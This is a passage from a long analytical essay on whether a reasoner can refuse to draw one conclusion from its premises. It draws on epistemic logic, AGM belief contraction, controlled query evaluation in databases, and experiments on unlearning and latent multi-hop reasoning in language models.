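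Halpern and Pucella discuss three reasons why a reasoner might not be omniscient: it lacks a concept, it lacks computing power, or it has an imperfect understanding of the situation. They do not include deciding not to draw a conclusion, but this omission is no argument against such restraint, since they were modelling reasoners with ordinary limits.

They also suggest that awareness is most useful to someone who doesn't care about the mechanism. For example, Alice may want to know how likely it is that Eve has decrypted a message, but have no idea what algorithm Eve uses. Alice can sensibly consider some worlds in which Eve is aware of the contents and some in which she isn't. Because this approach leaves out the mechanism, a consistent awareness model of a restrained reasoner is very weak evidence that anyone could build such a reasoner.

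### Why some obvious step must be missing

One compromise is a reasoner that always draws the easy conclusions but sometimes misses the hard ones, which works well for some kinds of difficulty. *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of "knows that" a reasoner can handle. A reasoner with depth two can know that Ann knows that Ben knows something, but can't know anything with a third layer. It still draws every conclusion within its depth. "Ann is older than Cal" has no layers, so any reasoner in this logic that knows the premises and the rule knows it too.

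If difficulty means the length of the proof, the compromise collapses. The argument is due to Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago, and Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, gives a compact version. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a reasoner holds some premises but lacks a conclusion that follows from them.
2. Since the conclusion follows, it has a proof. This is a finite series of sentences that begins with the premises and ends with the conclusion, and each new sentence comes from earlier ones by a single use of a simple rule.
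3. The reasoner holds the premises and lacks the last sentence, so there must be a first sentence in the series that it lacks.
4. It holds every sentence before that one, including those from which the simple rule yields it.
5. A single use of a simple rule is an obvious step.
6. So the reasoner has missed an obvious step.

So a reasoner that never misses an obvious step is logically omniscient. Rasmussen applies the argument to impossible worlds and extends it to awareness sets. Neither an impossible world nor an awareness set can include every easy consequence of what it contains without also including every remote one.

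The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt, because even one use of a simple rule may not be obvious to anybody if each sentence fills a page. But that reason doesn't apply to the cases of Ann and Cal, where the sentences are short and each proof is a single step once the reasoner has the right rule.

The collapse argument supports the case for restraint in one way. If every reasoner who isn't omniscient misses an obvious step somewhere, then missing one doesn't by itself show that a reasoner is defective. A critic has to explain what is wrong with missing the particular step in question.

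But an ordinary reasoner will take the step once somebody points it out, while a restrained one has to go on missing it. The restrained reasoner also has to miss a step in every proof of the forbidden conclusion, because the argument applies to each proof separately. Refusing to add "Ann is older than Cal" blocks both the proof through Ben and the proof through the birth years. But "Ann was born before Cal" has its own proofs, which the reasoner also has to block.

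### Steps that take time and effort

Rasmussen replies that the argument treats a reasoner's beliefs as if thinking took no time. A competent reasoner can hold two premises now and their conclusion a moment later. In between, it has not yet taken an obvious step, but it is still competent.

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis had already developed step logics, later called active logics, in which each step of reasoning is one use of an inference rule. Rasmussen asks for a logic in which a limited reasoner's knowledge does not automatically include the results of any rule, but a reasoner that knows the premises and the rule can draw the conclusion if it has the resources.

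Rasmussen's example is Mary, who is about to leave the house. She sees that it is raining and knows that if it is raining, she should wear a rain jacket, but she doesn't yet know that she should wear one. The logic contains the statement that after some use of the rule "from p and if p then q, infer q", at a certain cost, she will know it. The cost is a whole number, which Rasmussen suggests reading as time. Costs add up from step to step, and the logic records which rules she used and in what order. Rasmussen also assumes that Mary forgets nothing as she reasons.

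This logic defines competence by what a reasoner can do next, so a competent reasoner can leave a conclusion undrawn. No axiom requires Mary to use the rule. A reasoner could work out that Dora is older than Flo, give the right range for Ben's birth, and never conclude that Ann is older than Cal, without violating any of Rasmussen's axioms. Thomas Ågotnes's logic of finite beliefs is similar. As Rasmussen describes it, an agent that knows a rule and its premises may derive the conclusion "if she chooses to". The logic does not explain why she would choose one way or the other.

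Logicians who explain why a reasoner stops usually say that it has run out of resources. Bjerring and Skipper (2018) consider what a reasoner can come to believe within a fixed number of steps. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, objects that nothing determines what the number should be, or why one more step would be too many. Even a limit of one step would let the reasoner draw the conclusion about Ann and Cal.

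In Solaki's own logic, the reasoner has limited resources such as time, memory and attention, and each inference uses some of them, for example three units of time and two of memory. The reasoner can make an inference only if it has enough resources left and recognises that the rule leads from truths to truths.

Solaki combines these costs with impossible worlds to trace what an inference does. Suppose a reasoner holds the two comparisons with Ben and considers two impossible worlds that contain them. The first world contains no comparison between Ann and Cal, and the second contains the denial that Ann is older than Cal. When the reasoner infers that Ann is older, a new world that includes this conclusion replaces the first, and the second drops out because the conclusion would contradict it. The conclusion now holds in every world the reasoner considers possible, so the reasoner knows it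 and has fewer resources left. If the reasoner never draws the inference, both worlds stay as they were.

Limiting a reasoner's resources is a poor way to keep it from drawing the forbidden conclusion about Ann and Cal. Suppose each inference about ages takes one unit of time. Finding the range for Ben's birth takes two inferences, one to get the earliest year from the facts about Ann and one to get the latest from the facts about Cal. The forbidden conclusion takes one. A reasoner with three units can make all three inferences, and a reasoner with one can't answer the question about Ben. Only a reasoner that has exactly two units and uses them on Ben first answers the permitted question and misses the forbidden conclusion. That reasoner could draw the conclusion with one more unit, so it isn't showing restraint.

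Solaki's logic could represent restraint because its rules are single inferences, such as the one about Ann, Ben and Cal, rather than general patterns. Solaki chose single inferences because people may find one instance of a pattern harder than another. A modeller could therefore make the inference about Ann require more effort than the reasoner has available, while the one about Dora requires little. But Solaki means the effort assigned to each inference to reflect experiments on how hard people find it, and there is no reason to expect that Ann is harder to think about than Dora.

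The modeller could instead remove the inference about Ann from the rules that the reasoner recognises as leading from truths to truths. But a reasoner that accepts the inference for Dora and not for Ann has made a mistake about logic.

The reasoner is most faithfully described as having the resources to draw the inference and recognising it as a good one, but never drawing it. Solaki's logic also allows for such a reasoner. But each rule in that logic consists of premises and a conclusion, so the inference the reasoner must not draw already contains the sentence "Ann is older than Cal". This causes no problem in the logic, because recognising a rule is different from believing its conclusion. A mind would need some other way to identify the inference, such as a ban on comparing Ann with Cal. None of these logics includes a process that could apply the ban while the reasoner was working on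 the question about Ben.

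## What else must be given up to be rid of one conclusion

If a reasoner draws every consequence of its beliefs but does not believe that Ann is older than Cal, it must lack some of the facts that imply it. The theory of belief change offers a way to measure what the reasoner loses by giving up those facts.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, which raise the same problem because repealing a provision achieves little if the remaining ones still imply it.

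AGM represents beliefs as a *belief set* K, a set of sentences that has closure. This means that K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is everything that follows from a set of sentences A. *Contraction* removes a sentence p and leaves the smaller set K÷p. *Expansion* adds p and everything that then follows, giving K+p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives six basic postulates for contraction.

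| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result contains everything it implies. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K÷p) | The result does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Contraction adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K÷p = K | If K did not imply p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |
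| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Putting p back restores every old belief. |

Closure and success together rule out rewordings of the forbidden conclusion, which a modeller using awareness logic has to remove one by one. "Cal is younger than Ann" implies that conclusion, so a closed set that lacks the conclusion can't contain the rewording either.

The exception for logical truths matters for Yudkowsky's mathematician, who must never learn whether 333 is prime. If the rules of arithmetic count as part of logic, no contraction can remove the answer. If they count as beliefs, the mathematician could give up some of them, but would lose a lot of other arithmetic too.

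Some philosophers question inclusion because people usually stop believing something when they learn something that contradicts it, and the new information should appear in the result. Restraint is an unusual case where inclusion fits well, because the reasoner has learned nothing against the forbidden conclusion and is only trying to be without it.

### Remainders and recovery

To lose as little as possible, a reasoner can look for *remainders*, which are subsets of K that don't imply p but would if any other sentence of K were added. There are usually several. In *partial meet contraction*, the reasoner selects the best remainders and keeps only the sentences they all share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

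Recovery is the most disputed of the six. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

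Recovery holds because every remainder contains the odd belief "if p then q" for each belief q in K. If a remainder lacked one of these, adding it would yield p, so the remainder would already imply "if (if p then q), then p". But this implies p by itself, because if p were false, "if p then q" would automatically be true, and p would follow. No remainder implies p, so none can lack "if p then q".

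After contraction, the reasoner in the example therefore still believes "If Ann is older than Cal, then Cal was born in 1960", and similar conditionals for the other three facts. If someone then tells it that Ann is older than Cal, it regains all four facts at once. This strange result comes from treating every consequence as a belief worth saving for its own sake.

### Cutting the four facts

A *belief base* avoids this by listing only the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently. All other beliefs are derived from these and are lost when their support is removed. The reasoner can still draw every consequence of its base, but contraction is applied only to the listed beliefs. Recovery then fails, as it should in the Cleopatra case.

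Sven Ove Hansson introduced *kernel contraction* for bases in 1994, and *Local Diagnosis* summarises the method. A *supporting set*, or "kernel", is a group of beliefs in the base B that implies p and contains no smaller group that does. An *incision function* σ selects at least one member of every supporting set. Kernel contraction removes exactly the selected members, leaving B \ σ(B⫫p), where B⫫p is the collection of supporting sets. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) proves that kernel contraction is equivalent to partial meet contraction on closed belief sets. On bases, kernel contraction is more general.

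Of the four facts, the two comparisons with Ben imply that Ann is older than Cal, and so do the two birth years. These pairs share no fact, so to avoid the conclusion the reasoner has to give up one fact from each, which it can do in four ways.

| Facts given up | When could Ben have been born? |
|---|---|
| Ben is older than Cal; Cal was born in 1960 | 1950 or later |
| Ben is older than Cal; Ann was born in 1950 | No limit |
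| Ann is older than Ben; Cal was born in 1960 | No limit |
| Ann is older than Ben; Ann was born in 1950 | 1960 or earlier |

Each way requires giving up two of the four facts, and none preserves the full answer, that Ben was born between 1950 and 1960. The loss is easy to count here, but researchers who remove facts from trained language models have to measure it. The reasoner may still guess that Ann is older, since losing the proof doesn't remove every reason to think it likely.

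It can reduce the loss by storing some answers beforehand. Suppose it works out Ben's range first and adds it to the base as a fifth fact. If it then gives up both facts about Cal, it keeps the full range and can't recover the facts about Cal. This works only for answers that don't themselves support the forbidden conclusion. A stored answer to "Who is the oldest of the three?" would imply that conclusion immediately.

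All of this assumes that the rules about ages are part of the logic. If they counted as beliefs, the reasoner could give them up and keep all four facts. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the reasoner would keep the rules it needs for Dora, Ed and Flo. However, *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking.

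### Why more supporting sets mean a larger loss

Suppose ten more people are, like Ben, younger than Ann and older than Cal. Each adds two facts, which form a new supporting set that shares no facts with the others. The reasoner now has 24 facts in twelve supporting sets. It must give up at least twelve facts, one from each set, and it has 2¹², or 4,096, ways to give up exactly twelve.

The reasoner can give up less when the sets of facts supporting a conclusion overlap. If it had ten separate reasons to think Ann older than Ben, and each led to the forbidden conclusion only through the fact that Ben is older than Cal, giving up that one fact would break all ten derivations. But when there are several supporting sets and no two of them share a fact, the reasoner must give up at least one fact from each, so removing a conclusion with many independent lines of evidence means losing many facts.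 Such a conclusion is also likely to be useful elsewhere, so the reasoner loses the most related knowledge in the areas where it knows the most.

Finding the smallest cut is an example of the hitting-set problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from each of several groups. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the yes-or-no version ("Is there a choice of at most k items?") is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Some cases are easy, such as when every fact compares two people's ages. The facts then form a network leading from Ann to Cal, and standard algorithms quickly find the fewest links to cut. But these algorithms don't apply when general rules combine premises into arbitrary groups.

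The reasoner also has to find the supporting sets, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of facts. According to Almeida and Casals, AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which makes it about as hard in the worst case as checking whether an argument in propositional logic is valid. Practical systems often use approximations. But an approximation fails if it leaves even one supporting set intact, because a reasoner that derives everything its knowledge implies will still draw the conclusion from that set.

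A more basic problem is that somebody has to find every supporting set, which means working out every way of deriving that Ann is older than Cal. If the reasoner does this itself, it draws the forbidden conclusion several times before removing any premises, and must then forget that it did. If somebody else does it, the reasoner ends up ignorant only because it no longer has the premises it needs, so it has not exercised restraint.

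### Answering questions around a secret

A reasoner could instead keep all four facts and control only what it tells other people. Database researchers call this *controlled query evaluation*. In 1983, George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied refusing to answer as a way to protect secrets. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti later compared refusal with lying.

Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* describes a system that keeps a log of what the questioner already knows and a list of possible secrets. Before each answer, a program called the censor checks whether the true answer, added to the log, would imply a secret. The paper assumes that the questioner knows both the list and how the censor works. It counts the system as safe if, for each secret, another possible database in which that secret is not true would have given exactly the same answers.

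Suppose the secret is that Ann is older than Cal, and a questioner asks about the four facts in order. The system confirms that Ann is older than Ben and refuses to say whether Ben is older than Cal. It confirms that Ann was born in 1950 and refuses to say whether Cal was born in 1960. The questioner ends up with the same two facts that the reasoner in the first row of the table kept. A different order of questions would have led to a different row.

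*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) defines an optimal censor by a maximal set of true answers that, together with the general rules, reveals no secret. This is very close to the definition of a remainder, and as with remainders, there may be several such sets.

But the system still has all its facts. It can tell the questioner that Ben was born between 1950 and 1960, because this and the two facts already disclosed imply nothing about Cal. A reasoner that had cut the facts about Cal could give the full range only if it had stored that range beforehand.

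But a refusal can itself disclose the secret. Suppose a censor refuses only when the true answer would be harmful. Asked whether Ben is older than Cal, it refuses if the answer is "yes" and says "no" if the answer is "no". A questioner who knows this rule, and knows that Ann is older than Ben, will take a refusal to mean "yes" and conclude that Ann is older than Cal. To prevent this, the censor must also refuse when the answer is "no", even though that answer would reveal nothing about the secret.

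The software developer Robert O'Callahan describes having this problem in *On Keeping Secrets* (2018). He had promised not to reveal that Google was developing its Chrome browser, and at a conference dinner somebody asked whether Google was working on a browser. Refusing to answer or changing the subject would have meant "yes". He was unwilling to lie, so he said something evasive. If he had always refused to discuss unreleased products, including ones that didn't exist, a refusal would have given nothing away.

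A database that can also answer "I don't know" gives the censor another option. If only "yes" is harmful, the censor can refuse both when the answer is "yes" and when the database has no answer, and still say "no" when that is true. A refusal then reveals only that the answer isn't "no". But the system can no longer always say "I don't know" when that is true. Biskup and Weibert identify four kinds of case in which the true answer itself would be harmful. They add three more in which the censor must also refuse, so that its other refusals don't reveal their reason, and prove that at least three additional kinds are needed.

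Their standard requires only that the secret might be false, so it permits a refusal that leaves the questioner almost certain of it. *Glomarization FAQ*, a forum post about the practice of neither confirming nor denying, uses frequencies instead. Someone who robs a bank on 1% of days could refuse to account for 2% or 10% of days. If those figures include the robbery days, half of the refusals would cover a robbery in the first case and a tenth in the second. Refusing more innocent questions makes each refusal less revealing, but it also makes the person less useful to talk to.

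Lying avoids suspicious refusals. The system could say that Ben is not older than Cal, but it would then have to keep later answers consistent with the lie. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) also describes a "hopeless situation" in which every possible answer is harmful. Suppose the questioner must not conclude either that Ann is older than Cal or that Cal is older than Ann, but knows that the system has their birth years and that the years differ. If the questioner asks whether Ann is older, "yes" and "no" each give one of the forbidden conclusions, and "I don't know" would not be believed. The system must either protect more information from the start, so that this situation never arises, or be allowed to refuse.

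If a database refuses some questions, every answer it does give can still be true, which is essential when, for example, a nurse is using it to choose a drug. This advantage seems decisive for a reasoner that is supposed to think well about everything related to a secret, because it will build on the answers it gets.

### One part of a mind questioning another

These results are about an outside questioner. They would apply to a single mind only if one part of it held the facts and answered questions, while another part did the reasoning that needed those facts.

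The first obstacle is that the censor has to recognise which answers would lead to the forbidden conclusion. In *Controlled Query Evaluation with Open Queries for a Decidable Relational Submodel*, Biskup and Bonatti (2006) point out that earlier work assumed the censor could solve any problem of this kind, however complex. They instead restrict the databases and questions to a class for which the censor's checks are decidable. Either way, some part of the mind has to be able to work out that Ann is older than Cal. The mind would then be hiding the conclusion from one of its parts, which is a weaker achievement than never deriving it.

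The questioning part may be easier to deal with than an outsider. Biskup and Weibert guard against someone who knows the rules and infers everything they can from each refusal. A part that accepted the ban might not try to do this. But if taking a refusal as a "yes" is one obvious step, the part could do it without trying, just as readers make simple inferences nobody asked for. Designers could also hide the list of secrets from the questioning part, and research on complete databases found that censors can be less strict when the questioner doesn't know the list. A capable part might still notice that it gets no answers about Cal.

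The wording of the ban can also reveal the forbidden conclusion. "Do not conclude that Ann is older than Cal" practically gives the answer away, since there is little point in forbidding a conclusion that nothing supports. "Do not work out which of them is older" reveals much less. Database researchers use the term *secrecy* for a policy like the second, which protects both a statement and its denial so that the questioner can't tell which is true. This looks like the better model for restraint, though it requires more refusals.

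### Whether a gap has to spread

Even if a reasoner can remove one conclusion, its other beliefs may be affected. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, argued that facts are so connected that a lie about one tends to require lies about others. In his example, a man says he was on a business trip, then that the details are confidential, and then, when the other person offers to thank his boss, that the boss is out of the office. If a missing belief had the same effect, forbidding one conclusion would gradually damage the beliefs connected to it.

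The essay itself makes a more moderate claim. Yudkowsky wrote that "not all lies spin out of control" and that silence carries less of this risk than lying. He also stressed that some connections are far too weak to use. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but no astronomer could look at the Moon and tell whether the penny landed heads or tails.

Yudkowsky's main example was weaker than he thought. He imagined a geologist who could tell that a pebble did not come from the beach where somebody claimed to have found it. In his follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he used a pebble from a driveway and conceded that, according to a geologist, most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would have worked. A commenter on the earlier essay also doubted his suggestion that a pebble reveals the law of gravity, since other forces hold a pebble together.

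Formal theories differ on whether giving up one belief can remove unrelated ones. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation called severe withdrawal, which avoids recovery. But for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them also means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs she cannot give up while keeping the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible. Kernel contraction does not have this effect. For example, removing two facts about Ann, Ben and Cal leaves everything about Dora, Ed and Flo unchanged.

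Yudkowsky was writing about false claims, and a false belief does more damage than a missing one. Suppose the reasoner decides to believe that Cal is older than Ann. In AGM, it must first give up its reasons for thinking otherwise, which means losing the same two facts as before. If it still believes that Ann is older than Ben and was born in 1950, its new belief implies that Cal is older than Ben and was born no later than 1950. Both conclusions are false, and each will lead to more errors. A reasoner that only lacks the forbidden conclusion doesn't gain any false beliefs as a result.

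New evidence creates problems for both reasoners. If a school record gives Cal's birth year as 1960, the reasoner with the false belief has to explain the record away, perhaps as a forgery or as being about a different Cal, and that explanation can itself be refuted. The record doesn't contradict anything the reasoner with the gap believes, but it forms a new supporting set together with Ann's birth year, so this reasoner must either ignore a reliable record or give up another fact.

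In what logicians call *credibility-limited revision*, an agent rejects new information that isn't credible. Here, the reasoner would instead be rejecting a credible record because of what it implies. So a gap spreads, at a rate that depends on how often new evidence bears on the question. Such evidence could turn up quite often about two people whose families keep photographs and school records, but might never turn up about how a penny landed on a particular day.

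## Language models that had facts removed

The four facts about Ann, Ben and Cal are few enough to remove by hand. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and nobody has a list of the facts it holds or of what they jointly imply. Researchers have still tried to remove single facts from such models for privacy, copyright or safety reasons. Some have then checked whether anyone could work out the removed fact from those that remain.

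Removing premises from a language model gives some idea of how readily a capable system reaches a conclusion that nobody stated, and of how much related knowledge is lost when someone tries to prevent it from doing so. It doesn't test whether the system can hold back from a conclusion when it still has the premises.

### Conclusions assembled from scattered text

One way to keep a fact out of a model is to delete every sentence that states it from the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still piece the fact together from hints scattered across many documents. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a place called "City 50337" and a city the model already knew.

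City 50337 had the coordinates of Paris, but this was not in any of the examples. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not rely on a nearby city to identify Paris. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not just match them to memorised figures. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each.

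The models were then asked which city a code number stood for, and they gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a typical food of the place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. The questions included none of the distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

This is close to what Yudkowsky expected of the system that was not supposed to model the basement. The training rewarded only good predictions of distances, yet the model ended up with something that worked like a belief about which city it was, presumably because such a belief improves the predictions. This happened without anyone needing to ask where City 50337 was, so a reasoner that relies on never taking up the forbidden question would have had no protection. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the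 examples into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, which suggests that the inference happened during training rather than when the model was asked about the city.

The same paper reports that models also inferred other kinds of hidden information. Models trained on flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gave 0.8 a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling those coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-3.5 could also write down many simple arithmetic functions after training only on their inputs and outputs, though it failed on some more complicated ones.

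GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. The researchers doubted that models of that time would do anything similar in situations that matter for safety, because the training sets had been built for the experiments and real text is much messier. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, but it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

A later experiment had more mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of them talking. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. The model clearly succeeded only with Pangolin. After a conversation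 full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely than before to call itself Axolotl.

### Removing a fact along with its support

Retraining a model from scratch every time someone wants a fact removed would be far too expensive, so *unlearning* methods adjust the finished model instead. The usual test is whether the model still answers a direct question about the fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. A method has *deeply unlearned* a fact when that fact no longer follows, by a given set of rules, from the facts left in the model. Success in giving up a belief is defined in the same way.

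To test this, the researchers invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about who is related to whom and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They added 48 rules about family relationships. For instance, if Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, the largest with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 family facts, one at a time.

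The researchers scored each attempt in two ways. For *recall*, they took a minimal set of facts whose loss would block the conclusion and measured the share of it that the method removed. There are usually several such sets, so they used the one that the method had come closest to removing. For *accuracy*, they measured the share of all the other facts that the model kept.

No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept in any of the four models. The best method, gradient ascent, runs the training procedure in reverse on the fact to be removed. It kept 77% of the other facts when its recall reached at least 0.8, and its recall was 0.75 when it kept at least 80% of them. It could erase the target fact alone without much harm, but deep unlearning of a single fact could mean removing more than ten others.

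The methods did the most damage to facts close to the target. At a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent left the two larger models with more than 80% of the facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, but only about 60% of the family facts. Accuracy excludes the minimal set, so this loss is in addition to what logic requires. The methods removed more than they had to, which is a different problem from the one that the theory of minimal cuts describes, and engineers may be able to fix it.

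Wyatt's parentage follows strictly from the other facts, but facts about the real world often imply one another less strictly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) removed 200 real-world facts from each of two models. They then gave the related facts that each model still held to a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the missing fact from them.

One removed fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still contained the facts that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, so the judge could make a good guess at the removed fact. Once the judge could use such related facts, the measured success of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most of the comparisons, and by over 30% in more than half. Only one method scored above 0.9 on the Llama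 model, and after that method was applied, the model gave the same answers as before to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts.

### Finding the cheapest cut

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the supporting facts more carefully in the newest of these experiments, reported in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They studied what two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, had learned about the Harry Potter novels. One example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which anyone can infer from knowing that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. For each model, they picked the 100 target facts with the most supporting paths, where a path is a chain of facts that together support the target.

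Their method has three stages:

1. *Search.* Starting from Ron, the program asks the model for related facts and follows them outward, looking for chains that end at Ginny. It also looks for names in the model's internal activity that did not appear in its answer, and tries those too.
2. *Select.* A language model checks whether the facts in each chain really support the target. The program then discards facts that the original model does not hold with enough confidence.
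3. *Sever.* The remaining facts form a network from Ron to Ginny. Each one has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that breaks every chain. An ordinary unlearning method then removes this set and the target.

The method uses the model's confidence in a fact as the penalty for removing it, so it tends to remove facts with lower confidence. Confidence is a rough substitute for usefulness, since a model can assign high confidence to a trivial fact.

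The main score measures how much the supporting paths have weakened. A path's strength is the model's lowest confidence in any fact along it. For example, if a model has confidence 0.9 that Ann is older than Ben and 0.8 that Ben is older than Cal, the path through Ben has strength 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second figure to 0.4, the path loses half its strength and scores 0.5. If the model gets either fact wrong after unlearning, or answers "Unknown", the path counts as broken and scores 1. The program averages these scores over all the paths for a target, and then over all the targets.

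Three other scores measure what the model has kept. The first is the share of questions about nearby facts, excluding the target and its supporting facts, that the model answers as it did before. The other two come from standard tests of general knowledge and of reasoning. The table gives the results on Qwen for one unlearning method, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while training the model on other facts it should keep.

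| What the researchers removed | Training examples of facts to forget | Weakening of support | Nearby answers unchanged | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Target facts only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Targets and all the support found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |

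The least damaging removal achieved most of the weakening with much less loss of nearby knowledge, while general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in any row. This gives some support to the view that a mind could lack one conclusion and remain competent, because the damage seems to be limited to nearby knowledge.

But trying to remove the supporting facts accounts for only part of the 0.883 weakening score. Removing the targets alone already gave 0.555, and part of the further gain came from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set to 236 examples, the score rose to 0.716, about halfway from 0.555 to 0.883.

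A badly damaged model can also get a perfect score, because every wrong answer counts as a broken path. On Gemma, two methods that removed all the support scored 1.000, but the resulting models scored zero for nearby answers and for reasoning. With the smallest cut, the same methods scored about 0.7 for weakening and 0.9 for nearby answers, so facts were harder to remove precisely from Gemma than from Qwen.

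A more serious problem is that the score is an average, while one intact path is enough to derive a conclusion. If unlearning breaks the path from Ann to Cal through Ben but leaves the path that uses birth years intact, the score is 0.5, and the forbidden conclusion follows as surely as before. The Qwen targets had about 32 known paths each. If the shortfall from 1 to 0.883 came entirely from untouched paths, an average target would still have nearly four open paths. Wang and colleagues define deep unlearning as weakening every path below some threshold, but the score in the table doesn't show how many targets met that standard.

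Results also got worse as the list of targets grew. With 50 targets on Qwen, the minimum cut scored 0.991 on average over five unlearning methods. The average fell to 0.915 with 100 targets and 0.729 with 200. The worst of the five methods fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers had ranked the targets by number of known paths, so the added targets had fewer known paths. They suggest that the search may have missed a larger share of the added targets' paths, which would have left the cut incomplete. A reasoner might have the same problem with a long list of forbidden conclusions, though it would not with only one.

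### Whether a model combines the facts it has left

All these scores describe the premises that remain. Wu and colleagues used rules to compute what would follow from them, Wei and colleagues had another model judge this, and Wang and colleagues asked the altered model about the supporting facts one at a time. None of the three scores depended on the altered model drawing the conclusion itself. This hardly matters for privacy, since an outsider who obtains the premises can draw the conclusion, but a model could hold every premise and still never combine them.

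There is good evidence that language models often fail to derive what their knowledge implies when they have to answer immediately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in a separate document. They also trained the models on hundreds of examples of how to combine such facts. The models recalled single facts almost perfectly. They usually gave the right birthplace for Russ's spouse when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

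One possible explanation is that a question passes through a fixed series of layers, and the model has to find Hay in one layer before it can look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the model finds Hay too late to use that fact. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained one model so that it stored the facts in the right order, but it still failed.

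The failure disappeared under other conditions. Models could combine two invented facts silently if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

This helps to explain the success with City 50337. The model had already learned what people eat in France before it linked the code number to Paris.

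If the pattern also holds for comparisons of age, a model that learned "Ann is older than Ben" from one document and "Ben is older than Cal" from another would probably miss the forbidden conclusion, that Ann is older than Cal, if it had to answer immediately. It would reach that conclusion if both sentences were in the prompt, or if it could write down one step. Similarly, in the experiments with human readers, people tended to make a simple inference only when they had both premises in mind.

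Questions about real facts are harder to interpret, because a model may have seen the answer itself in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in that text. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the unstated link between them was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in that example.

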